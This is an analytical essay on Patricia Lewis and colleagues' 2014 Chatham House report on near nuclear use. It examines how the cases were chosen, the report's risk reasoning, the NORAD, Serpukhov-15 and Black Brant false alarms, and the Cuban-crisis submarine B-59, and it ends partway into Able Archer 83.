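# "Too Close for Comfort": Patricia Lewis and the record of near nuclear use

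## What the report set out to show and how it chose its cases

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The usual explanation is nuclear deterrence, the idea that the threat of nuclear retaliation has frightened states out of attacking. In *Too Close for Comfort*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) doubt that this is the whole explanation. They describe 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which they believe nuclear weapons were nearly used by mistake, and they credit the escapes partly to luck and partly to individuals who broke protocol.

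Patricia Lewis, the lead author, is a nuclear physicist and a former director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). In 2014 she was research director for international security at Chatham House, the London international affairs institute that published the report. Her co-authors were Heather Williams and Sasan Aghlani, who both worked on nuclear weapons policy at Chatham House, and Benoît Pelopidas, a lecturer in international relations at the University of Bristol.

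### A contribution to the disarmament debate

The governments of Switzerland and Austria supported the project while a group of states was trying to change how diplomats talk about nuclear weapons. Ritchie (2014), in *Nuclear disarmament and the humanitarian initiative*, describes the effort as an attempt to rethink the weapons in terms of their "unacceptable and unmanageable" humanitarian consequences. Norway hosted the first conference on the subject in Oslo in March 2013, with 128 states attending. Mexico hosted the second in Nayarit in early 2014, with 146, and Austria was preparing a third in Vienna for that December.

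The Oslo meeting had dealt mostly with the effects of a nuclear detonation. At a Vienna panel in May 2014, the Austrian disarmament director, Alexander Kmentt, explained that risk and probability had come up as a new issue at Nayarit, according to VCDNP's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014). Lewis presented the report at the same panel. The report gave a reason to think that a detonation might happen, which the argument about consequences had lacked.

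The report was launched at the United Nations in New York, where states were meeting to prepare the 2015 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under this 1968 agreement, five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and the other members promise not to acquire the weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *2014 NPT PrepCom Calendar of Events* (2014) lists a lunchtime event on the report, hosted by the Swiss foreign ministry, on the opening day, 28 April. The online summary of *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis and Pelopidas, 2014) carries the same date.

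The report had sponsors with a cause, and its acknowledgments name Norway, Mexico and Austria, the three conference hosts. That is no reason to doubt any particular case, and Lewis and colleagues write that they do not intend to undermine current nuclear policies. But they were writing for an audience that wanted to hear about risk, so the cases are worth checking with that in mind.

### How a false alarm could start a war

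A state that relies on deterrence must be able to retaliate even after a surprise attack. It therefore keeps an early-warning system of satellites, radars and computers that detect missile launches and report them to commanders. Missiles in fixed silos are vulnerable because an attacker knows where they are. To avoid losing them, a state can adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when warning systems report an attack, before any warhead has landed.

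This protects the missiles but leaves little time to decide whether to launch them. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner. In that time, operators must judge the signal, commanders must reach the head of state, and the head of state must decide. If they all believe a false signal, the launch they intend as retaliation starts the war. Lewis and colleagues cite a 2012 estimate that the United States and Russia each kept about 900 warheads on full alert, ready to launch in minutes or hours.

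Command and control consists of the people, rules and equipment that a state uses to authorise, launch or hold back its nuclear weapons. It must ensure that the weapons fire when the legitimate leader orders it and never otherwise. Measures that speed up an ordered launch tend to make it harder to prevent any other launch. Most of the report concerns failures of prevention, which could lead to inadvertent use, meaning the use of nuclear weapons because of error, false information or miscalculation, without any considered plan to start a nuclear war.

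### The 13 cases

Lewis and colleagues chose cases of near nuclear use, which they define as incidents in which people considered using nuclear weapons and came close to doing so because they misjudged or misread the situation. They were interested in human judgment, and their definition excludes much that other writers count as nuclear danger.

The report excludes weapon accidents. A bomb that catches fire on a runway could kill many people without anyone having considered using it. The journalist Eric Schlosser had just published *Command and Control* (2013), a history of such accidents in the United States, and the report does not repeat his list. It also excludes missing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium used to make weapons, although the amounts can be large. A plant in Pennsylvania lost track of 100 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in the 1960s.

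"Too Close for Comfort" also leaves out two well-known crises. Some historians see a nuclear dimension in the Berlin crisis of 1961, but Lewis and colleagues judge that deliberate hedging by both sides, not misperception, drove the escalation. The other omission is the siege of Dien Bien Phu, the French stronghold in Vietnam that fell in 1954, even though the United States may have considered transferring nuclear weapons to the French.

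The table lists what remains, with the cause that Lewis and colleagues assign to each case.

| Date | State | Incident | Assigned cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 1962 | Soviet Union | Nuclear-armed submarines near Cuba ("Operation Anadyr") | Miscommunication |
| 27 October 1962 | United Kingdom | Bombers and missiles on alert in the Cuban missile crisis | Conflict escalation |
| 27 October 1962 | United States | Spy plane strays over Soviet territory ("Black Saturday") | Conflict escalation and miscommunication |
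| 22 November 1962 | Soviet Union | False warning through the double agent Oleg Penkovsky's code | Espionage |
| October 1973 | Israel | Arab–Israeli war | Conflict escalation |
| 9 November 1979 | United States | False alarm at NORAD, the North American air defence command | Exercise tape |
| 3 June 1980 | United States | Second false alarm at NORAD | Faulty computer chip |
| 25 September 1983 | Soviet Union | Satellite false alarm at Serpukhov-15 | Technical error |
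| 7–11 November 1983 | Soviet Union, United States | NATO exercise Able Archer-83 | Misperception of a military exercise |
| 18–21 August 1991 | Soviet Union | Failed coup against Mikhail Gorbachev | Loss of command and control |
| 25 January 1995 | Russia | Norwegian research rocket ("Black Brant") | Mistaken identity |
| May–June 1999 | India, Pakistan | Kargil crisis | Conflict escalation |
| December 2001–October 2002 | India, Pakistan | Kashmir standoff | Conflict escalation |

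The total of 13 depends partly on how incidents are divided into cases. Four of the cases occurred within two months in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis or its immediate aftermath, so they are hardly independent of one another. Lewis and Aghlani (2016), in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons*, count 12 cases from the same material by merging the two NORAD alarms.

The rule also fits the list loosely. Five rows give conflict escalation as all or part of the cause, which is not obviously the same as misjudgment. If deliberate hedging disqualifies Berlin, it is hard to see why the British alert of October 1962 stays in, since British forces were responding to a real crisis. In some of the false alarms, officers dismissed the warning before any political leader could consider using nuclear weapons. A strict reader could remove cases from the list, while a more generous one could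 add some, such as Brasstacks, the 1986–87 Indian military exercise that alarmed Pakistan, which Lewis and colleagues discuss only as background to Kargil.

### Why the "sloppy practices" stand apart

Separately from its 13 cases, the report collects examples of "sloppy practices", its term for lax safety and security in the handling of nuclear weapons. These episodes need not involve near nuclear use. Lewis and colleagues include them to show that nuclear risk did not end with the Cold War and that the organisations in charge tend to overestimate their control.

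The clearest example dates from 30 August 2007, when ground crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under the wings of a B-52 bomber, which then flew to Louisiana. Three different groups were required to make three further checks after the missiles left storage, but they did not. The weapons were missing for 36 hours. The flight crew did not know what they were carrying, so they would not have known to follow the emergency procedures for nuclear weapons if something had gone wrong. Still, nobody had considered using the missiles.

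The second episode took place on the night of 3–4 February 2009, when HMS Vanguard and Le Triomphant, British and French submarines carrying ballistic missiles, collided at low speed in the Atlantic. The French defence ministry at first said that its submarine had hit an object, probably a container. Lewis and colleagues concede that the episode may not show sloppy practice at all, and they see no point at which it could have led to inadvertent use. But they are concerned that two NATO allies kept their submarines' positions secret from each other.

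The American cases from 2013 concern the people responsible for nuclear weapons. The Air Force dismissed the general in charge of all 450 of its intercontinental missiles, reportedly over alcohol. The Navy suspended the second-in-command of US Strategic Command during an inquiry into counterfeit casino chips. The Air Force also punished two missile officers for sleeping on duty with the blast door open, and Minot Air Force Base removed 17 officers from launch duty after a poor inspection.

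The separation matters because a disgraced officer's gambling is evidence about discipline, and only very indirectly about the chance of a nuclear war. Later accounts have tended to blur it. The University of Bristol's press release, *Report reveals 13 ‘disturbing’ nuclear near-misses*, lists sloppy practices alongside miscalculation and error as causes of the near misses. A 2022 paper from Chatham House itself also describes the incidents as often resulting from sloppy practices. Lewis and her colleagues are partly to blame, because their findings cite the conduct of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who reported the 1983 satellite alarm as false without being sure, as a sloppy practice with a good outcome.

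### A risk formula without numbers

To get from incidents to a judgment about danger, Lewis and colleagues use a standard formula:

Risk = Probability × Consequence

"Too Close for Comfort" takes one example from Schlosser. In 1955 a US Army office calculated an acceptable probability of an accidental detonation by comparison with earthquakes and other natural disasters of the previous 50 years. It settled on 1 in 100,000 per year for a hydrogen bomb going off inside the United States, and 1 in 125 for the much less powerful atomic bomb. The tolerable probability shrinks as the consequences grow. These figures are the risks officials were willing to accept, not estimates of how likely a detonation was.

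A footnote to the same passage quotes Kaplan and Garrick (1981), who in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* call "probability times consequence" misleading and prefer "probability *and* consequence". To illustrate their objection, suppose one hazard has a 1 in 10 chance each year of killing 100 people, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million. Multiplying gives ten expected deaths a year for both, but hardly anyone would regard them as the same risk.

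Kaplan and Garrick define risk instead as a set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do. Sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities, starting from the worst, gives a curve that shows the chance of suffering at least a given level of damage. The product in the simple formula corresponds to the average of this curve, Σpᵢxᵢ. The average does not show the rare catastrophe in the tail, which matters most with nuclear weapons.

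The conflict matters little in practice, because Lewis and colleagues never multiply probability by consequences. They say that a single number cannot express risk and that analysts usually grade it as low, medium or high. Their main finding is that the risk is high, because the probability of inadvertent use is above zero and higher than had been widely thought, and the consequences would be extremely serious.

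The argument is weakest on the size of the probability of nuclear use. Showing that it is "above zero" is not enough, since a one-in-a-trillion chance is also above zero. "Higher than had been thought" is a stronger claim, but Lewis and colleagues give neither an earlier estimate nor a new one. The cases can give someone who assumed that deterrence had made nuclear war practically impossible a reason to reconsider. How much that person should change their view depends on how close each incident came to nuclear use, which has to be settled case by case.

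### Secrecy, and whether the risk is rising

Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is thin. Governments classify the documents, and the people responsible for errors have little reason to talk. Lewis and colleagues found many cases less well documented than they would have liked, and they relied partly on official statements from governments with an interest in how the incidents were described. They warn that the incidents can be interpreted in other ways and invite readers to do so. They also caution that doctrines and political systems differ, so an incident in one country does not show that the same could happen in another, but that no country should think itself exempt.

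Secrecy also skews the list. Britain and the United States release more information than most nuclear powers, and "Too Close for Comfort" asks readers not to take this openness as a sign of greater danger. The report found no reported cases in China and very little information about North Korea, but it doesn't treat the lack of information as reassuring. It says the 13 incidents may be all there were, or many more may remain hidden.

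Kaplan and Garrick deal with an incomplete list of scenarios by adding a category, "other", for every scenario nobody has thought of, and estimating its probability too. They point out that this estimate can always draw on the fact that nothing in the category has happened yet. Outsiders can't rely on that evidence for near misses, because an incident may have happened and been kept secret. Finding unknown incidents would lengthen the list of near misses, but better documents on the known ones could shorten it.

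On near misses, Lewis and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to say whether the risk has increased, because nobody knows how many there have been. They write only that the *perceived* risk has been shifting upwards again after a post-Cold War lull, and they give five reasons. Three are the growing number of nuclear-armed states in regions of high tension, continued reliance on the weapons, and the threat of nuclear terrorism. The other two are that researchers had underestimated the probability of inadvertent use or accident, and the damage that fire and smoke would do. Pressenza, a news agency, reported the study less carefully, saying it warned of risks "on the increase" that "appear to be rising" as more countries acquire the weapons.

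Pressenza had some basis for its version, since the spread of nuclear weapons is the first of the five reasons. But learning in 2014 about a false alarm from 1983 should also raise one's estimate of the danger in 1983, so it does not change the estimated trend. Chatham House made the bolder claim later, on other grounds. *Reducing nuclear weapons risk* (2023) opens with "Nuclear risks are rising globally" and cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

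## Four false alarms from missile-warning systems

In four of the 13 cases, a warning system reported an attack that was not happening. Declassified memos describe the two American false alarms almost minute by minute. The Soviet and Russian ones are much less well documented, and accounts of them rely largely on what participants said afterwards.

In 1979, four American command posts received missile warnings: NORAD in Colorado; Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a backup in Maryland. When a possible launch appeared, duty officers held a conference call. These calls had three levels. The lowest, a Missile Display Conference, was routine and happened 1,500 to 2,000 times a year. The second, a Threat Assessment Conference, brought in senior officers and triggered precautions such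 as sending up airborne command posts. Only the third, a Missile Attack Conference, included the president, and none of the alarms of 1979 and 1980 reached that level.

### 9 November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation got into the live warning display. Lewis and colleagues describe an exercise tape left in the system, but *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

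The screens showed about 1,400 missiles, and the system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained what followed in a top-secret memo to President Jimmy Carter. Brown's memo is attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a memo by William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski.

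Brown wrote that within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw that the warning data conflicted. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars had detected none. The early-warning satellites were also working normally and had detected no matching launches. Lewis and colleagues credit only NORAD's access to radar data, which understates how many independent checks there were.

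Brown put the time needed to dismiss the alarm at under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to judge that there was no attack. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack *was* under way. This contradicts both accounts and is probably a mistake.

By then the Pentagon had called a Threat Assessment Conference, and ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, the latter without the president. Accounts conflict on whether nuclear forces were put on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes missile crews on heightened alert and bomber crews sent to their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered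 a higher alert for any nuclear force. The U.S. Department of State gave NATO allies the same assurance in its *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), adding that the fighters had carried no nuclear weapons.

The telegram was partly meant to reassure, since NATO was about to decide on new missiles for Europe. Brown's memo is harder to discount, because he was writing secretly to the president and admitted other mistakes in it. The two versions may also conflict less than they seem to. Launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning of attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, and a crew could receive such a warning without anyone raising its formal alert level.

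The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter within days that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially concerned by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders about it. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. But Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

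### 3 June 1980: random twos

The second American alarm lasted longer, although the evidence against it was available from the start. Brown's memo to Carter, the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and Victor Budura's talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* (1980) allow this reconstruction, starting at about 2.25 a.m. in Washington:

| Minute | On the screens | Response |
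| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–2 | SAC: 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | – |
| 12–14 | Pentagon: 200 submarine-launched missiles | Pentagon calls a Missile Display Conference |
| 14–24 | Pentagon: 220 land-based missiles, all shown as having already landed | Pentagon moves up to a Threat Assessment Conference |
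| 26 | – | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32–33 | – | Conference ends, then SAC's alert |

The fault was in a small computer that converted NORAD's warning data for transmission to the other command posts. When there was nothing to report, it was supposed to send a string of zeroes, but it began inserting random 2s, so that 000 missiles might become 002 or 200. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed an attack. The displays at the other posts also included data directly from satellites and radars, which showed no attack.

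Brown told Carter that the duty officers had therefore known from the beginning that the alarm was probably false. That makes a launch seem less likely, but it also makes the events of that half-hour harder to explain. NORAD had judged the information false before the Pentagon escalated to a Threat Assessment Conference, which then sent up an aircraft. The officers seem to have kept following the procedure for a possible attack after they stopped believing there was one.

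The 3 June error was the second of three in ten days. On 28 May SAC's screen had shown 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the Maryland post had shown 9,000. After 3 June NORAD added a software trap to catch the fault, but the trap failed on 6 June, when almost the same information appeared. Odom reported to Brzezinski in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) that some SAC crews had started their engines again. This time the officers went no further than a Missile Display Conference. Budura's paper records a new rule that SAC would change its posture only if NORAD had confidence in the warning or the sensors' own data supported it.

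The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip and the design of the message, but Brown later told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again under test. The GAO, Congress's auditor, criticised poor management and inadequate computers in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). In 1985 it testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", and that the fixes had cost more than $16 million.

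The defence consultant Peter Huessy argues in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* that such language greatly exaggerates the danger. His claim is part of an argument about whether land-based missiles are destabilising. It is reasonable for June 1980, since starting a bomber's engines is a reversible step and every sensor contradicted the screen. But the political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, asks what would have happened if the error had coincided with a real Soviet missile test or come during a crisis. The sensors might then have seemed to confirm the warning, or officers might have been readier to believe it.

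In November Brown had found the episode reassuring overall, but in June he told Carter that the new failures "weaken further my confidence in the computer system". He also worried that officers used to false alarms would ignore a real one.

### Which alarm woke Brzezinski?

The best-known story about these alarms comes from Robert Gates, a former member of the National Security Council staff who later ran the CIA, who said he had heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and he told Odom to confirm the launch and make sure SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back to say there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. He was a minute from calling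 Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches.

Lewis and colleagues date the calls to 3 June 1980 in their chapter of cases but tie them to the 1979 alarm in their findings. Other sources also disagree about which alarm prompted the calls. The National Security Archive chose November 1979 in 2012, which fits Gates's mention of exercise tapes. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, chose June 1980, but a nearly identical text published a week earlier, Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), gives the November explanation.

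June 1980 fits Gates's account better than November does. The November alarm began shortly before nine in the morning in Colorado, when Washington was at work, whereas the June alarm began about half an hour before 3 a.m., the time Gates gives. The June screens went from 200 missiles to 2,020, which is also closer to his numbers. Odom was listening to the June conference and wrote, "I monitored the call last night – eerie", a line the National Security Archive has since published. If the calls came in June, Gates or Brzezinski mixed up the causes of the two alarms. Brown's memos to Carter about the alarms do not mention the calls, so the story still depends on Brzezinski's memory as Gates retold it.

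The date affects how serious the incident seems. If Odom was relaying what he heard on the June conference, the duty officers already disbelieved the numbers he passed on. Brzezinski might have woken Carter with a warning that NORAD had rejected. That would have been dangerous, but NORAD's negative assessment would have been available to Carter before he decided anything.

### 26 September 1983: five missiles

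Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was covering another officer's shift at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites. Relations with the United States were very bad, and earlier that month a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Shortly after midnight an alarm sounded. The satellite data indicated that the United States had launched five Minuteman missiles.

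According to Lewis and colleagues, protocol required Petrov to relay the attack warning immediately to his superiors, up to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. They would have had eight to ten minutes to retaliate. He reported a false alarm instead, partly because Soviet planners expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles. The system also could not identify the missiles' trails, so he could not confirm that they existed. He then had to wait 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right.

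Petrov later said sunlight might have caused the false alarm. With the satellite in a certain position and the atmosphere in a certain state, American territory could reflect sunlight towards the sensor like a mirror. He said this was very hard to calculate in advance because both the satellite and the Earth were moving.

It is uncertain whether a launch would have followed if Petrov had passed the warning on. By these figures, confirmation would have come only after the time for retaliation had run out, so a commander who insisted on it would have given up the chance to launch on warning. But five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet arsenal, so the commander would have lost little by waiting. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that someone above Petrov might have reasoned as he did.

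"Too Close for Comfort" also cites General Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet command-and-control officer, who regarded frequent false alarms as a sign of how unreliable the technology was. Frequent false alarms would make officers slower to believe a new one, but they also create more chances for someone to believe one. In this case, the attack warning went no further than Petrov. The evidence of what he did is good and comes mostly from interviews he gave about two decades later. The common claim that he prevented a nuclear war depends on what his superiors would have done if he had passed the warning on, which is unknown.

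### 25 January 1995: a rocket to study the northern lights

The 1995 alarm went further up the chain of command than the other three. Norwegian scientists at the Andøya range launched a Black Brant XII rocket to study the aurora over Svalbard. It was much larger than Norway's earlier rockets, used a first stage from a retired American tactical missile, and climbed 930 miles. To Russian radar operators at Olenegorsk, it looked very much like a Trident II, the missile carried by American submarines.

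A single missile heading towards northern Russia would make little sense as a full attack. But Russian officers could not rule out a nuclear explosion high above the country, intended to disable their detection systems with an electromagnetic pulse before a larger strike. Within minutes, President Boris Yeltsin received one of the three briefcases used to authorise a nuclear launch. He spoke by phone for several minutes with General Mikhail Kolesnikov, the chief of the General Staff, as they followed the rocket's path. Eventually it became clear that the rocket would come down outside Russia, near Spitsbergen.

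On 21 December 1994, Norway's foreign ministry wrote to neighbouring states, including Russia, to give notice of the launch, but the message apparently never reached the radar crews. Kolesnikov told the press that Norway had given "no precise time". Lewis and colleagues reply that the letter did provide this information, but they describe it as giving a launch window from 15 January to 10 February, depending on the weather. Kolesnikov may have been literally right, even if a competent system for handling notices should have prevented the alarm.

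Accounts differ on how serious the incident was. In 1998 the American senator Pat Roberts described several minutes of "wild confusion" in Russia. Nikolai Sokov, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces whom Lewis and colleagues cite, gives a much calmer account, in which the warning system worked properly. The radar detected a real rocket that was at first misidentified, and tracking it for longer cleared up the mistake.

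Sokov's reading seems more accurate. Handing Yeltsin the briefcase was a step towards a possible decision, but it does not show that he was inclined to launch. The evidence for what happened around him is also thin. Lewis and colleagues rely on an interview in Peter Pry's book *War Scare* for the delivery of the briefcase, and they have no Russian document comparable to Brown's memos. Still, this is the only one of the four alarms in which a leader with the authority to launch is known to have considered the warning while the supposed missile was in flight.

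### False alarms disclosed since 2014

Another American alarm became public in 2022, when the National Security Archive published *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, five weeks before the NORAD simulation, the Pentagon put Odom on a Threat Assessment Conference after a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon registered an object from space as a submarine-launched missile. Odom told Brzezinski that it made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

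His memo from that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), shows that only one of the three west coast radars had reported the launch, though with high confidence, and that the predicted impact point was 150 nautical miles out to sea. Technically, the Pentagon duty officer should have started a more urgent call that included Brzezinski, Brown and General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officers considered this but did not do it, and Odom writes that they should have. As in Petrov's case, people held back from what procedure required, but their choice was easier because the warning was of a single missile headed for the ocean.

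In May 1967, radio emissions from a solar storm overwhelmed American early-warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain. Air Force officers at first suspected Soviet jamming, which they could have taken as preparation for an attack, and they readied aircraft. Military space-weather forecasters then identified the sun as the cause. No screen showed incoming missiles, but this kind of false warning is arguably worse because the radars that could have disproved an attack were out of action. The incident became widely known only in 2016.

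### Automation and human control

Lewis and colleagues ask how long people can go on making the cautious choices that ended these alarms safely. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system that left less room for such choices. According to the National Security Archive, a few officers in a bunker could use it to send launch orders to the missile force if set conditions were met, such as nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership.

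More recent political commitments, none of them treaties, concern artificial intelligence. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Humans were in control throughout the June 1980 alarm, and they still started the bombers' engines because of a number on a screen. They could see that the number was wrong because the sensor readings were shown separately. If an AI system had combined everything into one assessment, an officer would have had less to check it against.

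## Crises, a misread exercise and a coup

Nine of the 13 cases did not start with an alarm from a warning system. Some of them came much closer to nuclear use than others. On one Soviet submarine, the captain appears to have ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, while in several other cases there is no sign that anyone considered using a nuclear weapon.

### The submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Peninsula for Cuba as part of the secret deployment that also took Soviet missiles to the island. The navy called its part of the deployment Kama, but Lewis and colleagues call it Operation Anadyr, which was the code name for the whole deployment. The navy's after-action report, USSR Northern Fleet Headquarters' *About participation of submarines* (1962), lists 21 conventional torpedoes and one nuclear torpedo per boat, whereas Lewis and colleagues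 write that each boat carried three nuclear torpedoes.

According to Lewis and colleagues, the captains could fire a nuclear torpedo in three situations: if depth charges ruptured the pressure hull, if the boat came under fire on the surface, or if Moscow ordered it. On three of the boats, the captain and the political officer had to agree. On B-59, three officers had to agree, presumably because Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was on board. The National Security Archive (2012) describes narrower oral instructions, which were to fire if an American attack holed the hull above or below the waterline. The difference matters because American aircraft later fired close to B-59 without holing it.

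The US Navy planned to signal Soviet submarines to surface by dropping practice depth charges, which are loud but do little damage. It issued the procedure on 24 October, and the State Department passed it to the Soviet foreign ministry. The submarine commanders said decades later that they never received it. But the campaigning magazine Peace News, summarising the historian Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*, writes that B-59 received the message before it dived on 25 October. Even if it did, the crew might not have recognised the signal. According to the USSR Northern Fleet Headquarters, the American explosions were impossible to tell from real depth charges, and some may have been real, since three of the boats had damaged antennas.

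By 27 October the Americans had been hunting B-59 for days. Its batteries were almost flat, the temperature inside was above 45°C, and men were fainting from heat and bad air. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not contact Moscow. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-interception team on board, writes in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* that after about four hours of explosions Savitsky ordered an officer to make the nuclear torpedo ready, shouting, "Maybe the war has already started up there." According to Orlov, Savitsky then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface instead.

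Lewis and colleagues follow this account and write that the boat had surfaced by 04:00 on 27 October. American deck logs record it surfacing that evening. The Soviet account may simply have the wrong date, because 04:00 on 28 October in Moscow was still the evening of the 27th off Cuba.

Arkhipov (1997), in *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, described a second dangerous moment, after the boat had surfaced, which the 2014 account leaves out. He said aircraft passed 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower 12 times, blinding the men on it with searchlights and firing about 300 cannon shots. He argued that if Savitsky had dived immediately, nobody would have stopped to ask whether the plane had been firing at the boat or beside it. But Arkhipov was answering a newspaper story that he regarded as a smear on the Soviet forces, and he said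 nothing about preparing the nuclear torpedo or about his own part.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, described that part in a 2012 interview that the National Security Archive has published. He said Savitsky believed he was under attack and called for an urgent dive and for torpedo number one, which was nuclear. A signals officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get down quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking, and called him back. Plokhy, in *The world's narrow escape from nuclear war*, tells much the same story and adds that the Americans were using a signal light to apologise for an aircraft that had dropped flares.

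The witnesses disagree about how far the order got. Ketov said it never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of *Nuclear Folly*, quotes a torpedo officer, Anatoly Leonenko, as saying he passed it on, and reports that Savitsky afterwards ordered the torpedo doors closed. Leonenko was better placed to know, because he was on B-59 and Ketov was not. But neither man saw what happened on the tower, and the captains' draft report of December 1962 does not mention the incident.

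This evidence does not establish the popular version, in which Arkhipov cast the deciding vote against a launch. According to Arms Control Wonk, Plokhy does not confirm that there was a vote. Arkhipov's intervention on the surface is better supported. So is Savitsky's order under water, which Orlov, Leonenko and the navigator, Viktor Mikhailov, all describe. Although preparing a torpedo is still some way from firing it, this is the strongest of the nine cases, because the captain thought war had begun, needed no further permission from Moscow, and started the preparations.

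Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that conditions at sea might have led Soviet commanders to contemplate using nuclear weapons more than once. On B-130, Captain Nikolai Shumkov also had torpedoes readied, but Lewis and colleagues think he did so mostly to keep the political officer from reporting him as reluctant.

### The other Cuban cases

While American ships were chasing B-59, Captain Charles Maultsby was flying a U-2 spy plane to the North Pole to collect radioactive samples from a Soviet nuclear test. The northern lights made it hard to navigate by the stars, so he strayed into Soviet airspace over Chukotka, opposite Alaska. Soviet fighters chased him for 300 miles. The Alaskan command sent two F-102 interceptors to escort him home. Because of the alert, they carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, and a pilot could physically fire them alone.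 Maultsby ran out of fuel and glided clear. Lewis and colleagues describe no meeting between the F-102s and the Soviet fighters, so the pilots apparently never had to decide whether to fire. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that the Soviet Union could easily have taken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber.

The British alert was much further from nuclear use. Fifty-nine of the 60 Thor missiles in Britain were at 15 minutes' readiness, and bomber crews recall spending some hours on 27 October in loaded aircraft at five minutes' readiness. Accounts differ on how much ministers knew. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, did not want to alarm Moscow, so he avoided visible steps such as dispersing the bombers. These preparations would have sped up any attack, but there is no evidence that anyone in London was considering one.

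The Penkovsky case is weaker still. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet intelligence officer spying for Britain and the United States, had a code for warning of an imminent Soviet attack: two telephone calls a minute apart, with three short breaths in each. The calls came after the Soviets had arrested him. Gervase Cowell, the head of the MI6 station in Moscow, guessed that the Soviets had broken the code and did not tell London, though he should have. Penkovsky's CIA handler did report the calls, and his superiors made further checks. Lewis and colleagues mention no military response, so even the warning that was passed on did not bring nuclear use any closer.

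### Israel, October 1973

In the first days of the 1973 war, Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked Prime Minister Golda Meir to authorise preparations for a "nuclear demonstration", an explosion to warn Israel's enemies. Meir refused. Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to one of her senior advisers, gave this account in an interview with the historian Avner Cohen. He said Dayan raised the idea while a meeting was breaking up, after the chief of staff had left, as if it were a technical matter.

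In this case, a senior official contemplated using a nuclear weapon, which the evidence doesn't show anyone doing during the British alert. But he proposed only preparations for a demonstration, and the prime minister turned him down. Nobody seems to have misread a signal, so the case fits poorly with a definition based on misjudgment.

### Able Archer 83

NATO held the exercise Able Archer 83 from 7 to 11 November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's false alarm. Staff rehearsed the messages and decisions needed to launch nuclear weapons against a Soviet advance in Europe, and simulated every alert level up to the highest.

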